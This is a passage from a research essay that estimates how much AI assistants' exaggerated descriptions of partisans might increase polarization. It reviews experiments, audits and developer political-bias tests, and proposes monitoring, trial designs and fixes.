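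Partisan animosity has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the long run. The low case equals about six weeks of that rise, too small a change for any survey to detect, and the high case equals about eight years of it. However, the formula gives a one-time change in level, while the historical rise continued for decades. With 50 percent retention, 97 percent of the shift is in place after five weeks. After that, animosity would rise further only if more people used assistants for politics, used them more often or got worse answers. If use spread gradually to the high-case level over eight years, animosity would rise at about twice its historical rate during those years and at its historical rate afterward.

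Within these ranges, reach and the effect per exposure matter most, and retention matters least. But retention would matter a great deal if it were close to 100 percent, because the formula multiplies a week's effect by 10 at 90 percent retention and by 20 at 95 percent. The experiments make retention that high unlikely, but a small part of each effect might never fade. If 2 percent of each effect were permanent, someone in the high case would become about 6 points colder every year for as long as the effects kept adding up. No existing experiment could detect a permanent effect that small, because 2 percent of a 2-point effect is 0.04 points.

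The exposure figures make the high case less plausible. It assumes an average of 1.2 exposures per adult per week, including adults who never use an assistant. If half of adults use chatbots as often as the average ChatGPT user did in 2025, there are only about 0.3 political messages per adult per week. The high case needs about four times that many exaggerated descriptions of partisans, so most would have to come from search summaries or other AI-written text. If one in ten political messages leads to a description of partisans, which is a guess, the shift is about 0.1 points even if each description has the high case's effect and retention.

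### If exposures don't add up, or if they help

The high case also assumes that a third exaggerated answer in a week does as much harm as the first. On that assumption, each person reached would end up 12 points colder toward the other party, although the average rating of that party is already in the 20s. In the stacking experiment, several treatments in one sitting did little more than one, which makes a 12-point drop hard to believe. If repeated answers only sustain the effect of one answer, each person reached ends up no more than 2 points colder, and the national shift falls from 4.8 points to 0.8.

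The belief-update rule also implies that users stop changing a belief once they agree with the assistant about it, though answers on new topics could still change other beliefs.

The formula leaves out the possibility that many exposures help. If 60 percent of answers made users 1 point colder and 40 percent made them 1 point warmer, users would become only 0.2 points colder on average. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, people who talked to the exaggerating bots became 4.3 points warmer toward the other party. They also became about 1 point colder toward their own, so affective polarization fell by 6.2 points among Democrats and 5.2 among Republicans. With the low case's reach, frequency and retention, 4.3 points of added warmth per conversation would improve the national average by about half a point, which is several times the harm in the low case. Ordinary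 answers would probably have much smaller effects than those ten-minute conversations, but we still can't assume that the average effect is harmful.

### Shared errors

When people learn about the other party from many unrelated sources, some sources exaggerate and others understate, and part of the error cancels out. Suppose that N equally influential sources make errors with a standard deviation of s, and that the correlation between any two sources' errors is c. The standard deviation of their average error is

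s × √(c + (1 − c) ÷ N)

If 100 sources have unrelated errors, their average is off by a tenth as much as a typical source. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average is off by 71 percent as much, and adding more sources barely helps.

Americans rely on a small number of AI assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT, about a quarter use Gemini, and smaller shares use the others. Switching between assistants may not help much, because every model in the audits of policy views by Jeoung and colleagues and by Bang and colleagues placed the parties too far apart on average.

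The formula already assumes that every exposure pushes in the same direction, so shared errors make that assumption more reasonable but don't justify a higher estimate. They could still add to the total, because people often check an impression by asking someone else, and two friends who got the same caricature from the same assistant may each take the other's agreement as confirmation. The concentration also has an advantage, because by fixing a single product, one company could improve the answers that nearly half of American adults get.

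### Assistant text in posts and news

People also read what others write with an assistant's help, so exaggeration could reach many who never ask a chatbot about politics. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, for such an influence. It compares the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with the same months a year earlier.

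By their estimate, the release made liberal authors' language more liberal and conservative authors' language more conservative, while comments became less toxic and hostile. Comments that a detector flagged as AI-written were more likely than others to echo the post they answered. If these findings are right, AI assistants can make political language more polarized while also making it more polite.

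However, the study's design may have produced the ideological result. Wang and colleagues classified authors by what they had written from June through November 2021, a period that includes the "before" months of the comparison year. People selected because their writing was unusually partisan in one period tend to write more moderately in the next, a pattern called regression to the mean. Liberal authors' language did move toward the center after November 2021, by 0.0029 on a scale from −1 to 1. After ChatGPT's release a year later, it moved only 0.0001 in the liberal direction. Almost all of the estimated effect therefore comes from the comparison year, and ChatGPT may have contributed little to it.

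The fall in hostility doesn't depend on how the researchers classified authors, but it may have happened because people calmed down after the 2022 midterm elections, which took place three weeks before the release. The study measured what people wrote, so it can't show whether readers came to like the other party more or less.

### Who the users are

The same number of exposures can have different effects depending on who gets them. Four percent of American adults use chatbots almost constantly and another 12 percent several times a day, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If effects add up, 30 exaggerated answers change the national average by the same amount whether they go to 30 people or to one. If effects level off after the first few answers, giving all 30 to one person does much less harm overall. But the average can hide a large change in a small group, since a 12-point drop in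 warmth among the 4 percent who use chatbots almost constantly would lower it by only about half a point.

People with strong political views are more likely to use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on surveys in dozens of countries, puts weekly use at 10 percent overall, 16 percent among people who are very left-wing and 15 percent among those who are very right-wing. Use is also higher among people who follow the news most closely, and in Ahler and Sood's American survey such people made the largest errors about who supports each party.

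If American chatbot users fit this pattern, many of them already exaggerate the other party's views more than the average voter does, so even an assistant that exaggerates is more likely to correct them. The average harm would then be smaller than a calculation based on typical voters suggests, provided the assistant gives these users the same answers as everyone else. An assistant that adapts its answers to hostile questions might answer them differently.

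### What assistants replace

The harm from an assistant's answer also depends on what the user would have read or watched instead. A mildly exaggerated summary leaves the user worse off if it replaces an accurate article, but may leave them better off if it replaces hostile posts like those Piccardi and colleagues added to people's feeds.

Shin's survey suggests that people mostly use chatbots in addition to other sources for now, though a single survey can't show which sources people stopped using. The Reuters Institute found that only 1 percent of people call AI their main source of news. Search engines may be different, because AI summaries replace some of the links people used to open. AISI found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a traditional search engine. That is reassuring about factual knowledge, but people can learn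 more about the issues and still have a less accurate picture of the other party's voters.

An assistant could also be better than the information sources it replaces. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used a chatbot based on vetted sources reported warmer feelings toward the other party's supporters. General-purpose assistants don't necessarily have the same effect, but the experiment shows that getting political information from a chatbot doesn't have to increase dislike between partisans.

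### What happened when people left Facebook and Instagram

We can check these estimates against experiments that paid people to stop using social media. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They offered a random 27 percent $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and the others $25 to do so for one week.

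Their measure of affective polarization combined feelings about each party's supporters, feelings about its candidates and beliefs about how smart its people are. Leaving Facebook lowered it by 0.031 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.030. Neither effect was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, and the largest plausible reductions were about 0.06. In an earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterms, the estimated reduction from leaving Facebook was 0.06, which was also not significant.

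Allcott and colleagues compare these figures with a long-run rise in affective polarization of 0.021 standard deviations a year. Leaving either platform offset about a year and a half of that rise, and at most about three years. Over roughly the same period, the gap between in-party and out-party ratings grew by about 0.7 thermometer points a year, so one standard deviation is about 33 points. By that conversion, leaving Facebook narrowed the gap by about 1 point, and probably by no more than 2.

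That makes the high case look implausible. Participants who kept their accounts and let the researchers track their app use spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook. If several hours a week on Facebook widened the gap by 2 points at most, three exaggerated answers a week seem unlikely to make people 12 points colder toward the other party.

Although the experiment was short, it should have detected a large effect if half of any effect fades each week, as in the high case. The two groups' accounts differed for five weeks, by which time only 3 percent of Facebook's earlier effect would remain. But the experiment couldn't detect attitudes formed over years of use that didn't fade when people stopped. Nor could it show how Facebook affects the whole country, for example by changing what journalists cover or what friends talk about, because everyone else kept using it.

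The experiment also shows that a single medium can make little difference to how often people get political information. Participants in the control group reported getting it about 26 times a week from the sources in the survey, and leaving Facebook or Instagram lowered that number by only about one. An exaggerated answer once a week would be a small part of someone's political information, alongside roughly two dozen other encounters with political news.

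People spent part of the time they saved on other apps. Among those whose app use the researchers tracked, the extra time on news and other social apps equaled about 26 percent of usual Facebook time and 57 percent of usual Instagram time. The experiment therefore measured each platform's effect compared with what replaced it, and we would want the same comparison for assistants.

These results may not apply to other countries. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, note that most such research comes from the United States and Western Europe and that social media's effects probably differ elsewhere. They plan a global field experiment to test this.

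### Why comparing users with nonusers misleads

No study seems to have followed the same people over time to see whether using assistants changes how they feel about the other party. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, describes the long-run influence of everyday AI use on political attitudes as untested. A single survey could easily measure both chatbot use and partisan feeling, but it would provide little evidence about whether one causes the other.

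The main problem is that people with strong political views are more likely to use chatbots for news. Suppose a fifth of the public are strong partisans who rate the other party at 10 on average, and everyone else rates it at 30. Suppose 16 percent of the strong partisans and 8.5 percent of the others use chatbots for news. Users would then rate the other party 2.7 points lower than nonusers even if chatbots had no effect. In the low case, the real effect on the people reached is about 0.6 points.

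Age could bias the comparison as well. Shin found that 27 percent of adults under 30 had gotten political information from a chatbot in the past week, compared with 11 percent of those 65 and older. If younger adults feel less hostile toward the other party for unrelated reasons, a comparison that doesn't adjust for age could hide harm.

A panel study compares each person with their own past, which removes differences between people that stay the same but not the effects of events that change both feelings and chatbot use. Zu found such an event in the WildChat data. When the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election, the share of American conversations that were political jumped by 3.9 percentage points. Among political conversations, the share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points and the share with emotionally charged language by 6.4. Neither increased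 detectably in other countries. A panel that surveyed Americans before and after the election might therefore find that those who began discussing politics with an assistant also grew more hostile, even if the election result caused both changes.

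## What monitoring would detect the effect

Detecting the effect would take several measurements, because each one misses something. An audit can find exaggeration in answers that hardly anyone reads, and the growing dislike found in a national survey may have nothing to do with assistants.

| Question | Measurement | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do assistants exaggerate? | Repeated audit against fresh surveys | How often users ask, and what they already believe |
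| How often do users get such answers? | Automated counts in real conversations | What users take away from an answer |
| Do the answers change beliefs and feelings, and for how long? | Randomized trial lasting weeks | Effects that take years, or that reach people outside the trial |
| Does the whole country change? | Tracking surveys around model releases | Effects too small or gradual to stand out |

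### A repeated audit of direct descriptions

The audit would ask assistants what each party's supporters think and compare the answers with recent surveys of those supporters. The closest existing tools use persona prompts. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer survey questions as particular people, then compared how well traits such as political leaning predicted the models' answers and real people's answers. Political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67 percent of the variation in a model's answers. Anyone can run their public benchmark on a new model, though an audit of ordinary answers would need different prompts.

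An audit's result could depend on which questions the auditors choose. If 90 percent of one party and 10 percent of the other support a policy, a model that attributes the party line to every partisan will look fairly accurate. Auditors who pick only such issues will miss most of the exaggeration. They should draw some questions at random from recent surveys, including issues on which the parties barely differ, and take others from what users ask. The audit should also cover support for violence and undemocratic acts, because false beliefs about that support may do more damage than false beliefs about partisans' views on taxes.

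A single survey question gives only a rough estimate of how much a model exaggerates the gap between parties. With 1,000 respondents from each party, a 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points. If a model puts that gap at 40 points, its party gap ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.6. Auditors should add up the gaps across many questions before calculating the ratio. When the real gap is close to zero, they should report the model's error in percentage points instead.

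Auditors should ask each question in three forms, requesting percentages, a single position on a scale, and an ordinary prose explanation, because the form may explain why earlier audits disagreed. To score the prose, they could show it to readers and then ask what share of each party the readers think holds the view. They could also count generalizations without numbers, such as "Republicans oppose the bill". They could separately count answers that attribute contempt or bad motives to one side, since that kind of content has most clearly raised dislike in experiments.

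In the invented border measure, support is 65 percent among Republicans and 35 percent among Democrats, but the assistant puts it at 90 and 10. The standard deviation within each party is 0.48 in reality and 0.30 by the assistant's figures, so the assistant shows 63 percent of the real spread. But on a yes-or-no question, the spread follows from the percentage. Only questions with longer scales can show whether a model gets a party's average right but places nearly everyone at that average.

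Auditors usually send questions through an API, the interface that programmers use, which bypasses whatever an assistant has stored about its user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit that used people's own accounts instead. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states installed a browser extension that asked each election question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the slant of each answer without knowing which setting had produced it.

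ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes, so the researchers subtracted the difference between two answers without memory from the difference between answers with and without it. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The sources and tone hardly differed, so the shift seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. These effects are small, come from a preliminary analysis, and concern slant, but the same design would show whether Democrats and Republicans get different descriptions of each other.

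The audit should cover Spanish as well as English in the United States, and other countries would need their own surveys. Where there are more than two parties, auditors could calculate a ratio for each pair. They should also repeat every question, because answers vary from run to run. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political questionnaires for models, treats language, wording and repetition as separate influences on the scores. It also reports that models told to be centrists gave nearly the same answers as they did by default, which the questionnaire placed on the libertarian left. A model's portrayal of centrists is therefore a poor substitute for survey data.

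An audit could ask an assistant sixty questions, each in three forms and two languages, with a Democratic cue, a Republican cue or no cue about the user. Repeating each combination ten times would produce 10,800 answers, which software could collect for every new model version. Auditors would need to keep some questions the same so that versions can be compared, and some secret so that developers can't train on them. They should also ask a sample of the public to guess the same figures, to see whether the assistant exaggerates more than people do.

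### What developers' political-bias tests measure

AI companies already test their models for political bias, but the published tests measure slant. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A GPT-5 model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's stance, giving political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without good reason. Checking for these faults doesn't involve comparing answers with surveys. An answer claiming that nearly all Republicans want a closed border and nearly all Democrats want an open one could avoid all five.

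One of OpenAI's example prompts is "Why are conservatives opposed to immigrants coming from the southern border?" OpenAI classifies this as a neutrally worded liberal question, but it assumes that conservatives in general are opposed. An answer that aimed for accuracy about voters would begin with how many conservatives are opposed. The published criteria don't require that, although the one about amplifying the user's stance might catch some of the worst answers.

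OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. If only 2.3 percent of responses are political, the share Zu found among North American conversations, up to 0.4 percent of political answers could be biased. At 18 billion messages a week, OpenAI's estimate would mean up to 1.8 million biased answers. Neither number includes answers that exaggerate both parties equally.

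Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing political positions. An AI grader checks whether the model helps equally well with both, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent on the first measure, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. A model that caricatured both sides equally could score 100 percent on that measure. Anthropic also says that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support, which is close to a standard against caricature, but none of the three measures tests for this.

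The test had changed little by September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the model, gives results on the same three measures. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), even-handedness rose from 94.9 percent for the previous model to 98.3 percent, partly because the new model gave more equal treatment to requests for funny stories that argue a political position. Two funny stories that ridicule each party's voters to the same degree would probably pass the test.

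Tests by outsiders have the same gap:

- Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 Swedish issues. The researchers compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parties, not with the views of their voters.
- *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares a model's tone and helpfulness on matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism.
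- A Washington Post investigation found that most of six leading chatbots leaned left, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. When the author of *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* reran the test under different conditions, the large slant disappeared and a slight left lean remained. An audit of exaggeration could be just as sensitive to its set-up, so auditors should publish their prompts and settings.

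*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the companies' tests for considering only the American liberal-conservative divide and for not checking the results with people. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 disputed issues. The paper defines a neutral answer as one that gets equal approval from both sides, at the highest level possible. Answers with one paragraph for each side did best most often, and their approval differed between the sides by less than 5 percent on average.

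But both sides can approve of an answer that gives a false impression of how many people are on each side. A reader given one paragraph for each side wouldn't learn that a third of Republicans agree with most Democrats. The study's method of grouping people by their position on the issue instead of by party is worth copying, because it leaves room for Democrats and Republicans on the same side.

Most of these tests rely on AI graders. Anthropic reports that its Claude grader agreed with a GPT-5 grader on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. But graders can agree and still be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the prompt had asked. The problem is worse for exaggeration,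 because a grader with the same stereotype of Republicans as the model it grades will mark the stereotype as accurate. Developers could avoid this by adding questions with known survey answers to the tests they already run.

### Counting descriptions in real conversations

Surveys are a poor way to measure how often people get AI answers that exaggerate partisans' views. The Algorithms+Elections Project reports that estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent, depending on the question. AI companies' records would give a much better count.

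Companies can analyze these records without having employees read them. OpenAI has estimated political bias in real traffic, and *GPT-5.5*, its safety report for that model, describes estimates of how often disallowed content appeared in conversations stripped of identifying details. A count of partisan descriptions could work the same way. A classifier would find answers that describe a party's supporters, then record the topic, any percentages, whether the statement was generic, and whether the user's question was hostile. The company would publish only totals, and only for groups large enough to protect individual users.

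A classifier would struggle to identify descriptions of a party's supporters accurately because they are rare. The rough estimate of exposure among ChatGPT users in 2025 implies that about one answer in 430 contains one. If a classifier found 90 percent of these answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of all others, only about 17 percent of the answers it flagged would be real descriptions. Human coders would have to check a sample of answers, perhaps from users who had consented, to estimate the error rate and correct the classifier's count. A company would also need to scan about 480,000 answers for the classifier to find 1,000 real descriptions.

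Software could automatically compare the percentages in those answers with survey results. Many answers will contain no percentages, and for many topics no recent survey will exist. In those cases, researchers can use the records to count how often assistants use generics, but not to measure how inaccurate those generics are. The count should also include AI search summaries and answers based on a web search. OpenAI left web search out of its bias test.

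Even a perfect count couldn't show what users believed beforehand or how much of the answer they accepted.

### A trial that lasts for weeks

To find out whether ordinary answers change how people feel about the other party, researchers could randomly assign people to use one of two assistants for about eight weeks. One group would use a popular assistant as it is, and the other would use a version adjusted so that its descriptions of partisans match survey data, with the same tone and length. Nobody would get a worse assistant than they could have used anyway, so the trial would avoid the ethical problem of deliberately misleading people. But it could only detect harm from exaggeration that the ordinary assistant already produces.

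Participants would rate both parties' ordinary voters before and after the eight weeks. Researchers should also measure behavior, for example by having people divide money with a stranger from the other party or choose whether to talk to one. Beliefs about the other party are harder to measure, because guessing a figure can itself make people reconsider it. Asking only a random half of the participants to guess at the start would show whether this happens. Those initial guesses would also let researchers check whether the ordinary assistant hurts people who started out well informed, even if it helps the rest.

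For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d points at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

people, where r is the correlation between ratings before and after the trial. The table uses the megastudy's standard deviation of 20.5 for partisan animosity.

| Difference to detect (points) | People per group, no earlier rating | People per group, earlier rating with r = 0.8 |
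|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26,400 | 9,500 |
| 1 | 6,600 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 1,650 | 600 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants. Collecting an earlier rating from each participant cuts the required number by 64 percent if the correlation between the earlier and later ratings is 0.8. The required sample sizes count only participants who finish, so a trial that expects to lose a quarter of its participants would have to recruit about 12,700 per group to detect a difference of half a point.

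Low exposure is a bigger problem than dropout. By the rough estimate for ChatGPT users in 2025, the average user would see a description of partisans about once every four months, so about half the participants might not see any in eight weeks. If only half see one, a 1-point effect on those who do becomes a half-point difference between the groups. Researchers could have every participant ask the assistant two questions a week about the other party's voters. That would measure the effect of such answers much more precisely, but exposure would be artificially high. Researchers could use the records of real conversations to measure how much lower exposure is in normal use.

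A follow-up a month or more after participants return to their usual assistant would test whether any effect lasts. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 2,400 people per group. If only a third of that difference remained, detecting it would take nine times as many, or about 21,400 per group, even with an earlier rating. A follow-up with 2,400 per group could show that a large effect had lasted, but it couldn't rule out a small permanent one.

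### Tracking surveys and natural experiments

National surveys are needed to tell whether partisan animosity is rising, but they can't show why. An increase might come from an election, a change in how politicians behave, social media, or a survey's switch from interviewers to online forms. A flat trend wouldn't rule out harm from assistants either, since an improvement elsewhere could offset it. Small changes are also hard to detect. Two monthly surveys of 1,000 people each have a margin of error of about 1.8 points on the difference between them, more than three times the half-point change we might be looking for.

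Simulated respondents can't replace real ones in a tracking survey, though they would be cheaper. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, compared feeling thermometer ratings generated by a GPT model with ratings from the ANES. The simulated ratings were badly biased, and their margins of error were too narrow to include the true averages. Tan and Zrnic correct for this by measuring the model's errors on the previous survey and using them to widen the margins. The correction works only if the new errors resemble the old ones, and they won't if people's feelings change in a way the model's ratings don't. A tracking survey is meant to detect changes in people's feelings, so it can't rely on that assumption.

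Model releases offer a better way to separate assistants from other causes. Suppose an audit finds that a new version of assistant A exaggerates much less than the old one, while assistant B stays the same. Researchers could survey both groups of users before and after the release and compare the changes:

effect = (A's users after − before) − (B's users after − before)

If assistant A's users warm by 0.8 points toward the other party and assistant B's by 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.5 points. Events that affect both groups equally cancel out. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two surveys, detecting a half-point effect would take about 10,600 users of each assistant.

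However, the two groups may react differently to the same news, especially if one assistant attracts more Republicans or younger people. Companies could solve this problem by giving the new version to randomly chosen users first. The comparison is much weaker if paying customers or the keenest users get it first. Even with random selection, a new version changes many things besides its descriptions of partisans, such as how much it flatters the user.

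Outages are random enough to serve as natural experiments, but they are far too short to measure an effect on polarization. If the average user sees a description of partisans every four months, a one-day outage would keep fewer than 1 percent of users from seeing one, and no survey could detect the resulting change in warmth. Researchers could still use an outage to learn which sources people turn to instead, which would help them judge whether the assistant's answers are better or worse than those sources.

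### Who has the data

OpenAI, Google and the other companies have records of users' conversations and of when each user's model changed, and they can assign model versions at random. Survey organizations have the data on what voters think. Linking the two would require users' consent and a secure way to match their survey answers to their conversations.

Outsiders can already audit models through an API, test the public products by hand, and study conversations that users have donated, all without a company's permission. Stray and colleagues describe the companies' neutrality tests as proprietary and vague about their methods, but Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, so other researchers can add a test for exaggeration. The Algorithms+Elections Project used a browser extension to collect answers from the personalized product itself. Participants read every answer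 before sharing it and could hide any part. Such methods are limited in scale, and people who install a researcher's extension may not be typical users.

Representative counts and randomized releases are still missing, and both need a company's cooperation. Academics and Meta set a precedent when they worked together on experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. Outside researchers should register their analysis in advance and control what they publish, because a company has an interest in finding no effect.

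### When to act, and what to change

An audit alone should justify fixing an assistant's descriptions of voters. If the party gap ratio is reliably above 1 across a broad set of questions, the answers are wrong and worth correcting, whatever their effect on polarization. Correcting them becomes urgent if the ratio is above the public's own, about 1.35 in the data from Jeoung and colleagues, because the assistant would then be making the average user's beliefs less accurate.

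More burdensome measures, such as new legal requirements, need evidence of harm to people. A reasonable trigger would be a trial in which realistic levels of use increase animosity by at least half a point and some of that increase remains at the follow-up. Half a point is about how much animosity rises in ten months at the long-run rate. With 9,500 people per group, the margin of error would be about 0.35 points, so a result close to zero would be strong evidence against an immediate half-point effect.

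The basic fix is for the assistant to look up a recent survey and give figures for both parties, with the date and the question's wording. If no good survey exists, it should say so instead of guessing. Users might accept this readily. In Stray, Yang and colleagues' study, approval was less than 10 percent lower for balanced answers than for answers that took the reader's side, although the study tested balanced arguments, not survey figures.

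Even when an assistant gives accurate percentages on each issue, readers may form a caricature by imagining that the same people hold every majority view. If 70 percent of a party's supporters take the party line on each of five unrelated issues, only about 17 percent take it on all five. The same problem arises in simulations. When Bang and colleagues adjusted two models' personas to match the public's overall answers to each question, the correlations between unrelated opinions were still 1.54 and 2.43 times as strong as among real people. An assistant that describes Republicans' views on several issues should therefore mention how many of them take the party line on some issues but not others.

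A developer who wants a low party gap ratio could overcorrect by training an assistant to stress common ground everywhere, including on issues where 90 percent of one party disagrees with 90 percent of the other. An audit should count a ratio below 1 as an error too. The parties also differ in more than their voters' opinions. Two groups of voters may be fairly close on abortion or taxes while the politicians they elect would pass very different laws, and someone deciding how to vote needs to know that. Surveys can also make people look better than they are. Democrats and Republicans both give democratic principles about 90 points out of 100, but these scores don't measure how many would abandon their own candidate for violating them.
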